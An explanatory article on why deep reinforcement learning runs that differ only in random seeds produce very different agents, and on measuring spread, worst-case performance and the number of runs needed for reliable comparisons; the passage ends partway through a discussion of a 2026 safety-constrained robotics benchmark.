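# Instability and poor worst-case performance in deep reinforcement learning

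## How deep reinforcement learning trains an agent, and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and shifts towards behaviour that led to higher numbers. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games from the screen image, beat the best humans at Go and make simulated robots walk. Developers now also use it to train language models. The method has two well-known weaknesses. Repeating the training with only the random numbers changed can produce a good agent one time and a useless one the next, and an agent with a high average score can still fail badly in particular situations.

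### The training loop

For example, an agent might have to learn to make a simulated two-legged robot walk forward. At each time step, the simulator gives the agent the *state*, a description of the situation (here joint angles, speeds and the tilt of the body). The agent then chooses an *action*, here a torque for every joint. The simulator advances the physics by one step and returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that is higher when the robot makes progress. From time to time, the training algorithm uses the accumulated experience to update the network, and the loop continues.

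One attempt at walking, from the starting pose until the robot falls or the time runs out, is an *episode*; 1,000 steps is a common limit. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. For the walker, it is a network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability distribution over torques. Training aims to increase the policy's expected return. A *run* is one complete training process, beginning with the initial weights, and typically lasts one to ten million steps for simulated robots.

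The walker learns from data that its own policy produces, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of examples. If the walker picks up a shuffling gait early on, it collects a lot of experience of shuffling and very little of striding, and its next update uses that data. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 copies each of two standard image classifiers and of several reinforcement learning agents, and the classifiers' results varied much less than the agents'.

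### Learning a value estimate, and learning a policy directly

Immediate reward alone is a poor guide to action, because a step that earns a high reward now may lead to a fall half a second later. Many algorithms therefore estimate a *value function*, V(s), which is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. A related function, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s.

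The obvious way to learn V(s) is to wait until the episode ends and compare the estimate with the return that actually followed. *Bootstrapping* does not wait. It corrects the estimate for one state with the help of the estimate for the next state, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is a small step size. Suppose the network estimates the value of the walker's current pose as 50 and the next pose as 60, and the step between them earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 59.4 = 60.4 and the error is 10.4, so with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 50 to 51.04. The agent can therefore learn from a single step, before it knows how the episode will end. However, the target includes an estimate from the same network. If the 60 was too high, the update passes some of that error to the earlier pose, and under some conditions such errors grow over repeated updates until the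 estimates diverge.

The alternative is to adjust the policy itself. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so. In the notation of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the direction of the update is the average, over a batch of steps, of

∇ log π(a | s) · Â

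where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s, and Â is the *advantage*. A simple estimate of the advantage adds up the rewards that followed the action and subtracts V(s), the return the network expected beforehand. This ties learning to rewards the agent really received, but sampled returns are noisy: one late stumble lowers the score of every good step before it. In practice most methods mix the two ideas. An *actor* network holds the policy, and a *critic* network estimates values to steady the actor's updates.

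### DQN, PPO and SAC

Much of the evidence on both weaknesses comes from three older algorithms, all of which Tanaka and Mahmood still used as test cases in 2026.

DQN (deep Q-network) learns Q(s, a) by bootstrapping and takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves for exploration. To keep its targets from shifting at every update, it computes them with a *target network*, an older copy of the weights that it refreshes periodically. Finding the highest estimate is easy for a handful of joystick positions but hard for continuous torques, so DQN is used for Atari games and not for the walking robot.

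PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly from sampled experience. It collects a batch of steps with the current policy, makes several passes over the batch and then collects a new one. PPO clips its objective so that once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction that appears beneficial, changing it further that way does not improve the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though they used only three seeds per task, a small sample for this problem. PPO has since become one of the most popular *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from data the current policy has just collected, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy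 Optimization* (2024).

SAC (soft actor-critic) pairs an actor with two critics. It bootstraps from the lower of their two estimates, because value estimates learned by bootstrapping tend to be too high. It also gives the agent a bonus reward for varying its actions, so that the policy does not settle on one behavior too early.

### The replay buffer

DQN and SAC store past experience and keep learning from it. At each step, the algorithm adds a *transition*, a record of the state, action, reward and next state, to a *replay buffer*. For each update, it draws a small random sample, called a *minibatch*, from the buffer. DQN usually keeps the last million transitions. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of SAC that keeps every transition and samples uniformly.

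The *replay ratio* is the number of updates per environment step, and SAC's default is one. A low ratio wastes data, which is a serious problem with a real robot because each step takes time and wears the joints. Raising the ratio gets more out of each step, but Nikishin and colleagues warn that the network may then overfit the little data it has seen.

A buffer that keeps everything also makes the algorithm reuse early experience more often than later experience. If the algorithm draws 256 transitions uniformly at random at every step of a million-step run, each stored transition has a chance of about 256/t of being drawn at step t. Summing over the rest of the run gives an average of about 256 · ln(1,000,000/i) draws for a transition stored at step i. That is about 1,770 draws for a transition from step 1,000 and about 180 for one from step 500,000. The algorithm therefore trains on what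 the walker happened to do early in the run about ten times as often as on what it did halfway through.

### Five places where chance enters

Before training, the program gives the network random *starting weights*. For *exploration*, PPO and SAC draw each action from a probability distribution, and DQN mixes in random moves. The *environment* may also add chance, such as by starting each episode in a slightly different pose. *Minibatch sampling* randomly selects the experience for each update. *Hardware arithmetic* can also vary, because a graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel threads and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The processor rounds every intermediate result, so a different order can change the last digit.

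Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed these five sources of chance. They built a version of DQN that controlled all of them and trained it on Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs of 20 million steps for each source. They tested every agent without exploration over 100 episodes, so that any difference would come from the trained networks.

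| Source left to chance | Mean final score | Standard deviation across five runs | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

The hardware row is the most surprising, because its five runs had the same starting weights, exploratory moves and minibatch draws, yet rounding differences alone left them 12% apart. The ranking of the other rows is less certain, since five runs are few and Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish statistically that starting weights matter more than exploration. The environment row is also somewhat less comparable with the others because the game itself was harder. At each step, there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the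 agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen.

Starting weights seem to have little influence on how well a run does, although the last row might suggest otherwise. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested this on five simulated control tasks, including a walking robot, with an actor-critic agent that learns from camera images. They started pairs of runs from identical weights and identical first experience, and left the environment, the choice of actions and the minibatches to chance. If the start largely determined how well a run did, the two runs in a pair should have scored similarly, but their scores were barely correlated.

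The two experiments used different algorithms and tasks, but their results are consistent. Varying one source of chance was enough to make runs diverge from one another, and runs still diverged when they shared the same starting weights and first experience. Removing any single source of chance would therefore probably not solve the problem. Chance also affects the final test of an agent, which covers a limited number of episodes, but Bjorck and colleagues found this effect small compared with the differences between runs.

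Real robots add another source of chance, sensor delays, which experimenters cannot replay (*A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019). Many differences between published results do not come from chance, however. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) distinguish intrinsic factors, such as random seeds and the properties of the environment, from extrinsic ones, such as the chosen settings and the code used. *Run-to-run variation* means the spread in results that remains when the settings and code are the same and only the random choices differ.

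### What a fixed seed does and does not do

Computers generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number, the *seed*. The same seed gives the same sequence, and therefore the same starting weights, exploratory choices and minibatch draws. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source of randomness its own seed and switched the graphics processor to repeatable arithmetic. Their five runs then matched exactly, including the weights. On a second machine, with a different graphics processor, operating system and library versions, the same program with the same seeds produced a different learning curve.

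Repeating a run exactly by fixing its seed helps an engineer find a bug, and it lets a sceptic check a surprising result without arguing about whether a failed reproduction was bad luck. But it doesn't change the algorithm, because the seed only picks one of the outcomes the algorithm could have produced. Suppose one run in five never learns to walk. With a lucky seed, every repetition succeeds. If somebody then lengthens the robot's legs by a centimetre, lowers the step size or buys a new graphics card, the same seed leads to a different run, and there is no reason to expect its chance of failure to be lower than one in five.

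The repeatable version of DQN produced identical runs, but its performance still varied widely during training. Nagarajan and colleagues tested it every 250,000 steps. From any given starting position of the game, its score rose and fell sharply from one test to the next, so a saved agent could be far worse from that position than the one saved just before it.

### Two separate questions

Let J(i, s) be the average return that the agent from training run i achieves in situation s. The quality of a run is the average of J(i, s) over situations. We can check whether training again gives an agent of the same quality by measuring how much this average varies across runs, and there are several ways to measure that spread. A single agent's worst-case performance is its lowest J(i, s) over a stated set of situations, such as different starting poses, slopes, or pushes from the side.

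Instability and poor worst-case performance can occur separately. Ten training runs might produce ten walking robots that all score 900 out of 1,000 but fall on the same patch of ice. Training is then consistent, but its worst-case results are poor. Alternatively, half of the runs might fail to learn anything while the other half produce robots that stay upright wherever anyone puts them. This wastes half of the runs, but the successful robots are fine to use once somebody has tested them all and discarded the failures.

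Average scores hide the danger on ice particularly well. Tanaka and Mahmood define a run's performance as its average return over all episodes, which suits their aim of comparing runs. If a walker scores zero in one of 200 episodes and earns the same return in each of the others, the zero lowers its average by half a percent.

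## Three kinds of variability and how each is measured

An evaluator has to look at the distribution of scores as well as their average to notice a fall on ice or a run that never learned to walk. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates three kinds of variability: across runs, across time within one run, and across episodes of a fixed policy, which has finished training and no longer changes. Sharp swings across time within a run are called *training instability*.

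When performance varies widely between training runs, an engineer has to train several agents to get one good one. If it swings within a run, the engineer has to save and test the agent often, because training may end while performance is low. Variation between episodes affects whoever uses the finished agent.

For each place, Chan and colleagues measure both *dispersion*, the width of the distribution, and *risk*, how bad its lower tail is.

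| Where scores vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Across runs | Interquartile range of the runs' scores | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Across time within a run | Interquartile range of the changes from test to test | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of drawdown |
| Across episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of the returns | CVaR of the returns |

### Dispersion and risk in ten runs

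The *interquartile range* is the 75th percentile minus the 25th, which is the width of the middle half of the scores. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst given fraction of outcomes. For a score X and a fraction α,

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X), the *value at risk*, is the score that marks off the worst fraction α. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 test episodes, CVaR is the average of the 50 lowest returns. The measure comes from finance, where Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, argued for it over value at risk alone. Value at risk is only a threshold, and it stays the same however bad the outcomes beyond it are.

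Suppose a robot is trained to walk in ten separate runs, and seven runs score 900 out of 1,000 while three score 0. The mean is 630, although no run scored close to that. The sample standard deviation is about 435, so a band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean covers 195 to 1,065. This band leaves out all three failed runs and extends past the highest possible score. CVaR at 30%, the average of the worst three runs, is 0. When Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO 100 times to swing a pendulum upright, the band of one standard deviation also left out the 30% of runs that failed.

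The interquartile range does reflect the failures in the robot example. The lower quartile is the third-lowest score, 0, and the upper quartile is 900, so the range is 900. But if one of the failed robots had scored 900 instead, both quartiles would be 900 and the range would be zero, even though two robots in ten still couldn't walk and the worst 20% still averaged 0. Chan and colleagues chose the interquartile range because a few extreme values hardly affect it and because training scores often cluster at two levels, one near the starting score and one near the final level. They pair it with CVaR because it doesn't measure the tails.

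The CVaR formula can give the wrong answer when scores tie, as Acerbi and Tasche point out. For the worst 40% of the original ten runs, the cutoff is the fourth-lowest score, which is 900. All ten runs scored 900 or less, so the formula averages all ten and gives 630, but the worst four runs average 225. Sorting the scores and averaging exactly the lowest four avoids the error.

### The standard error shrinks, the spread does not

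Many papers shade a narrower band around the mean, the *standard error*. This is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, and it indicates how far the measured mean is likely to be from the mean of a very large number of runs. If three runs in ten keep failing, the two quantities behave like this:

| Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
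| 10 | 630 | 435 | 137 |
| 40 | 630 | 418 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 630 | 413 | 13 |

After 1,000 runs, the evaluator knows the mean to within a few dozen points, but the next run is as likely to fail as the first was. Confidence intervals for the mean also narrow as runs are added, which is why Chan and colleagues rule them out as a measure of dispersion. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction and recommends describing the spread with a *tolerance interval*, a range that, with a stated confidence, contains the performance of a stated share (say 90%) of all the agents the algorithm would produce. This interval is wide when runs are few and settles towards the true range as they accumulate. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer a simpler measure, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

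If a rare kind of failure doesn't occur in a sample of runs, no statistic computed from that sample can reveal it. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and found that about 5% of runs ended with very low scores. Ten runs have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of these, so an experimenter who stops at ten will probably report too high a mean and too small a spread. Patterson and colleagues found about 20 runs enough to show the variation in this example. That seems optimistic as a general rule, since at a 5% failure rate 20 runs would still include no failures about 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 59 runs.

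They also warn against discarding bad runs as outliers. The *interquartile mean*, a popular summary, averages only the middle half of the results. It makes sense across many games when some are trivial and others nearly impossible, but on a single task it can hide the runs that matter. In Cliff World, a small grid with a cliff along one edge, some of their DQN agents learned to always jump off the cliff immediately. If fewer than a quarter of runs end like that, the interquartile mean leaves them all out.

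### Drawdown within a run

Scores should change during training, so the spread of all the scores in a run is a poor measure of its stability. Chan and colleagues therefore take the change from each test to the next and compute the interquartile range of these changes within a sliding window. Steady improvement is not instability, so a robot that gains exactly 50 points between tests has zero dispersion by this measure. But so does a robot that loses exactly 50 points each time, and only the risk measures detect that steady decline.

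One of these is the CVaR of the changes themselves, the average of the sharpest drops from one test to the next. The other uses *drawdown*, the drop from the best level so far:

drawdown at test T = score at T − best score up to and including T

Here is a short learning curve with ten tests:

| Test | Score | Change | Best so far | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | +300 | 400 | 0 |
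| 3 | 700 | +300 | 700 | 0 |
| 4 | 600 | −100 | 700 | −100 |
| 5 | 500 | −100 | 700 | −200 |
| 6 | 400 | −100 | 700 | −300 |
| 7 | 800 | +400 | 800 | 0 |
| 8 | 500 | −300 | 800 | −300 |
| 9 | 750 | +250 | 800 | −50 |
| 10 | 850 | +100 | 850 | 0 |

The agent loses 300 points twice, once gradually over tests 4 to 6 and once suddenly at test 8. The change column shows one large drop and three modest ones, while drawdown reaches −300 both times. The worst 20% of the drawdowns, two out of ten, average −300. The final score of 850, the highest in the run, shows neither setback. In a *collapse*, by contrast, training does not recover from the drop.

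Drawdown depends on how often the experimenter tests the agent, because more frequent tests reveal more peaks and troughs. Chan and colleagues therefore advise using it to compare algorithms only when all are tested on the same schedule. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses the CVaR of drawdown to compare methods for making individual runs more stable, but does not examine whether different seeds reach the same level.

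### Episodes of a fixed policy

A finished policy can still score differently from one episode to the next, because its starting position varies, its sensors are noisy or it picks some actions at random. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) gives the example of a robot that cooks breakfast. Policy A makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about one day a week. Policy B makes a slightly less good breakfast every day. The two have the same expected return, but most people would probably choose B.

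In experiments with simulated robots, Flageat and colleagues ran each trained policy 256 times and measured the spread of its returns as the median distance from the median return. For SAC on a four-legged robot called Ant, the spread was about 1.7 in the standard setting with random starts and about 119 when they added noise to the robot's actions during both training and testing. For TD3, a related actor-critic algorithm, it rose from 0.7 to 108. The spread therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy, and a figure measured in a simulator without action noise may be far too low for a robot with worn motors.

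Flageat and colleagues suggest ranking policies by the mean return minus a multiple of the spread, with the user choosing the multiple according to how much consistency is worth to them. The ranking also depends heavily on how spread is measured. Suppose policy A makes a superb breakfast, which scores 10, 85% of the time and burns the eggs, which scores 0, the other 15%. Policy B always scores 8.5. Both policies have a mean of 8.5, and both have a median distance from the median of zero, because most of A's breakfasts score exactly its median of 10. If that distance is the measure of spread, the policies tie whatever multiple the user picks. CVaR at 15%, the mean of the worst 15% of scores, is 0 for A and 8.5 for B.

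Variation between episodes can also be mistaken for variation between runs. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with ten seeds per algorithm, then had every agent play 100 games. In one set, all ten agents had similar, wide distributions of scores, so training was consistent across runs even though each agent's scores varied widely from game to game. An experimenter who tested each agent on only a few games could easily have attributed this variation to the seeds. In another set, which played Q*bert, the mean score was about 2,425, but this was among the scores the agents got least often, because individual agents tended to do either much better or much worse.

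Testing more episodes fixes the sampling problem and takes far less computation than training an agent. However, it doesn't make the test cover more kinds of situation. CVaR over episodes weights situations by how often they come up in the test, whereas worst-case performance over a stated set of situations counts every one, however rare.

### The best performer is not always the most reliable

Chan and colleagues applied their measures to five algorithms on simulated robotics tasks. They trained each algorithm 30 times on each task, for two million steps per run. Besides PPO, SAC and TD3, they tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, and DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm that TD3 builds on. They then tested the last saved policy from each run on 30 episodes of 1,000 steps.

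During training, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equally good, but SAC was more reliable on every measure, both across runs and across time. After training, both algorithms still had the best median performance but ranked relatively poorly for reliability across episodes. Chan and colleagues divided the spread by median performance, so the poor ranking isn't simply due to higher scores varying more.

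They also analysed existing results for four members of the DQN family on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. These were DQN, a version of Rainbow (which adds several improvements to DQN), and two algorithms, C51 and IQN, that estimate the distribution of possible returns instead of just its average. Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, in some cases by a statistically significant margin.

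A user can't assume that an algorithm with a high median score is reliable, or that one with consistent runs will produce a policy with consistent episodes. How much reliability a user gives up by choosing on median score is harder to say. Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks, which shows their order but not the size of the differences. They had also tuned the robotics algorithms for final performance, and settings chosen for reliability might have produced a different order. The Atari evidence on bad runs is also limited, because the worst 20% of five runs is a single run. The ranking can depend on the task as well. SAC's runs were usually at least as consistent as those of TD3 and the other algorithms, but slightly less consistent on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

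### Low dispersion with poor performance

An algorithm that always fails has no dispersion. If all ten walking robots score 0, the standard deviation and interquartile range are both zero, and a comparison based on spread alone would rank this algorithm above one whose robots score between 800 and 900. Tanaka and Mahmood ran into this problem when they compared four algorithms, so their main comparison of spread excludes every task where even the near-best runs of at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000.

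CVaR of scores across runs handles an algorithm that always fails better than dispersion does, because the worst runs still score 0. But CVaR of changes or of drawdown shares dispersion's weakness and can make a failing agent look stable. If an agent never learns, its score never rises and then drops, so its drawdown stays at zero throughout training.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) report a less extreme case in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, which applies Chan and colleagues' measures to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained 25 agents for each reward design and tested every final policy on 1,000 episodes, reporting the worst 5% as well as the average. One of the five designs penalised the agent only when the attacker controlled every machine. Performance under this reward fluctuated much less during training than under the more detailed rewards that developers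 usually write for such agents. But on average, agents trained with it let the attacker take over more machines than agents trained with any of the other four designs.

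## How much results differ between identical runs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, point out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2017 used five runs or fewer per algorithm. To test how much results from so few runs could differ, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained TRPO, a close relative of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with the same settings but different seeds. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), even though only the seeds differed. Henderson and colleagues report the same t and p values, and the two papers share authors, so both probably describe the same experiment.

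A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large when no real difference exists. A p-value of 0.0016 would mean that only about one random split in 600 would differ this much, but the reported figures are averages of t-tests over the whole of training, so they shouldn't be read that literally. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two halves did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). Islam and colleagues also describe DDPG as unstable on both robots, but they support this only with learning curves, not a statistical test. Because they used one split per robot, they could show that two halves of the same ten runs can differ significantly, but not how often this happens.

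Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests give a false alarm by finding a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah and tested for a difference. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave false alarms slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, gave them about 10% of the time.

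False alarms with five runs are therefore less common than the 2017 example suggests, as long as the experimenter uses a suitable test and reports every run, but neither was standard practice. Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the best few of several runs, which biases the score upwards.

### A hundred runs per task

Tanaka and Mahmood measured run-to-run variation on a much larger scale. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, which makes 11,800 runs. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. For every task, they computed the distance between a near-worst and a near-best run as a share of the possible scores:

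range = (P₉₅ − P₅) / (M − m) × 100%

P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' performance, and M and m are the highest and lowest returns on the task. On the 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots, these limits are 1,000 and 0. The other 11 tasks have no obvious limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the highest and lowest returns from any of their experiments. If seven in ten walking robots score 900 out of 1,000 and the other three score 0, the range is 90%. On a task where a simulated walker has to stand upright, PPO's runs scored from about 200 to about 900, a range of roughly 70%.

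Dividing by M − m makes tasks with different reward scales comparable. However, the percentile range can leave out rare failures. If four runs in 100 fail completely, the 5th percentile falls among the successful runs. Tanaka and Mahmood accept this limitation because a range from the worst run to the best would depend on only two runs.

Some score distributions look like a bell curve, some have a long tail on one side and some have two separate peaks. A standard test of normality found a significant departure from a bell curve in about 68% of the results, but with 100 runs the test also detects mild departures, so not all of these are badly misshapen. The two-peaked distributions cause the most problems. On the pendulum task, for example, the 30% of PPO's runs that failed form a peak near zero, well away from the successful ones.

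When runs split into two groups like this, an average learning curve is misleading because it falls between the groups and shows a steady, mediocre improvement that no agent had. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest drawing all the individual curves faintly and highlighting the three runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so that every line shows how a real agent learned.

### Comparing four control algorithms

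Tanaka and Mahmood also ran TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 100 times on each of the 48 Control Suite tasks. Both algorithms learn a model that predicts the results of actions, use it to plan a few steps ahead, and rely on a value estimate for everything after that.

| Algorithm | Steps per run | Average range, whole run | Average range, last 100,000 steps | Average median score, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
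| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% | 11% | 40% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% | 17% | 41% |

Because performance is averaged over all of training, two agents that end up equally good can still have different scores if one learned earlier. If timing were the only difference, the range of performance across runs should shrink towards the end of training as slower runs catch up. For PPO and SAC the range grew, so their agents were not equally good when training stopped, though longer training might still close part of the gap.

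TD-MPC had the narrowest range and a median far above those of PPO and SAC, after a twentieth as many training steps as PPO. TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher median than TD-MPC but a wider range.

The average ranges cover only the 21 tasks that all four algorithms learned at least partly, meaning that their near-best runs reached 200. They fell short on 26 of the 48 tasks for PPO, 24 for SAC, 19 for TD-MPC2 and 17 for TD-MPC. So even TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four, learned little on about a third of the tasks. Selecting tasks separately for each algorithm gives similar average ranges of 28% for PPO, 19% for SAC, 13% for TD-MPC and 18% for TD-MPC2.

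For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained several supervised networks, including the image classifiers mentioned earlier, and found no range above 5%. They consider 5% a reasonable limit for reinforcement learning too, and conclude from TD-MPC's 12% that even advanced methods vary too much for practical use. The comparison with classifiers is informative, but they say the limit is a rule of thumb. Losing five points of accuracy in labelling photographs is not equivalent to losing five points of return in walking, and how much variation is acceptable depends on the job and on whether somebody can test each agent before using it.

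On Atari, an algorithm that scores much higher than another can still vary almost as much between identical runs. Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five games, for 50 million steps per run. Rainbow's average median score was 57% of the scale, compared with 23% for DQN. Their average ranges were much closer, at 14% for Rainbow and 17% for DQN, and rose to 21% and 24% over the last 500,000 steps.

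### Where runs agree more closely

Averages over many tasks hide large differences between tasks. On the standing task where PPO's runs were hundreds of points apart, the runs of TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 stayed close together. PPO's runs also vary more on some tasks than on others. Adding normalisation to its networks narrowed the range of its results, but the same change did little for SAC.

Identical runs should agree most closely in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and doesn't act in the environment during training. Every run learns from the same recordings, so an early mistake can't lead to worse data. The value estimates and the policy still change during training.

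In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) use offline learning to study agents that learn to reach goals, such as a position in a maze or a place to put a cube. They try 64 combinations of two settings, with five seeds each, and divide training into four phases. After each phase, they find the combination with the best success rate, pick its most typical seed, and start every run of the next phase from that seed's saved network. This leaves even less to chance than offline learning alone, because the seed determines the starting weights only in the first phase. It determines the minibatches, and the goals that the algorithm assigns to the recorded experience, in every phase.

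Close agreement between seeds under these conditions would be weak evidence that training from scratch is reliable. All the later runs continue from a network that already works reasonably well, so they exclude failures that would occur at the very start of training. Töpperwien and colleagues also score each combination by the interquartile mean of its five seeds, which leaves out the best and the worst, so a single failed run would not lower the score.

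### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a change to an algorithm improves it. The answer depends on the size of the improvement compared with the spread between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and the engineer trains each version n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference δ reliably, that standard error has to be small enough that

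δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) · σ√(2/n)

where z_α/2 sets the risk of a false alarm and z_β the risk of missing a real difference. Solving for n gives the number of runs needed for each version:

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ² / δ²

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss. The two constants are then 1.96 and 0.84, so n is about 15.7 · σ²/δ². The table applies this formula to a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100 and to the average standard deviations that Tanaka and Mahmood measured for three of their algorithms.

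| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version to detect 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (TD-MPC) | 11 | 29 | 64 |
| 5.0 | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 6.6 (SAC) | 27 | 75 | 169 |
| 11.2 (PPO) | 79 | 218 | 489 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. With the five runs per algorithm that were usual in 2017, an experimenter could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.8 standard deviations, or 20 points for PPO. The gap between Rainbow and DQN is larger than that, and even Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones, so a few runs are enough to establish it. A gain of 2 or 3 points would take many more runs to detect.

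In an example from Colas and colleagues, five runs of each algorithm were too few to reliably detect a real difference. They compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the robot's actions and another that adds it to the network's weights. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, a gap of almost 40%, but Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that a test with five runs of each version had a 51% chance of missing a difference of this size, and that ten runs of each would reduce that chance to 19%. With ten runs of each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

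The calculation's accuracy depends on the value of σ, which experimenters usually estimate from a small pilot study. An estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and quite often the error is much larger. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a comparison needs 17 runs, but the calculation gives only seven because the pilot underestimated σ by 40%. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, followed by an experiment with more runs than the calculation gives. They also advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

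The formula also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, and failed runs break that assumption and inflate σ. Suppose walking robots score 900 when training succeeds and 0 when it fails, and a new version lowers the failure rate from 30% to 20%. The average rises from 630 to 720. The standard deviations are 412 for the old version and 360 for the new one, and using both in the formula gives about 290 runs of each version. Experiments with five or ten runs can therefore rarely demonstrate even a substantial improvement in reliability.

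### Pooling a few runs over many tasks

Few laboratories can afford hundreds of runs on one task, so researchers often combine a handful of runs on each of many tasks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed a widely used method for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). The experimenter takes the interquartile mean of all the scores. Five runs on each of 48 tasks, for instance, provide 240 scores, and the interquartile mean averages the middle 120. The experimenter then computes a bootstrap confidence interval around this mean to show how uncertain the comparison between algorithms still is.

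Pooled results work well for comparing algorithms across a whole collection of tasks. They don't show how likely the next run on a single task is to fail, and Tanaka and Mahmood blame the emphasis on them for the neglect of variation within tasks. Agarwal and colleagues also proposed plotting the full distribution of scores, which keeps the failures visible. However, examining tasks one at a time would require a separate curve for each algorithm on each task, or more than 100 curves for PPO and SAC on the 59 control tasks. A percentile range reduces each curve to one number but needs many runs to be accurate. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that this makes it less suitable when each run is very expensive, as it is for large language models.

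### Three seeds against twenty

Faster simulators have made large numbers of runs practical for at least some robotics tasks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present tasks in which the agent must earn reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behavior, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. The physics runs on a graphics processor, and a PPO run of 500 million steps on one task takes 13 minutes. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, 1,280 runs in all, and measured how the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score changed as they added seeds.

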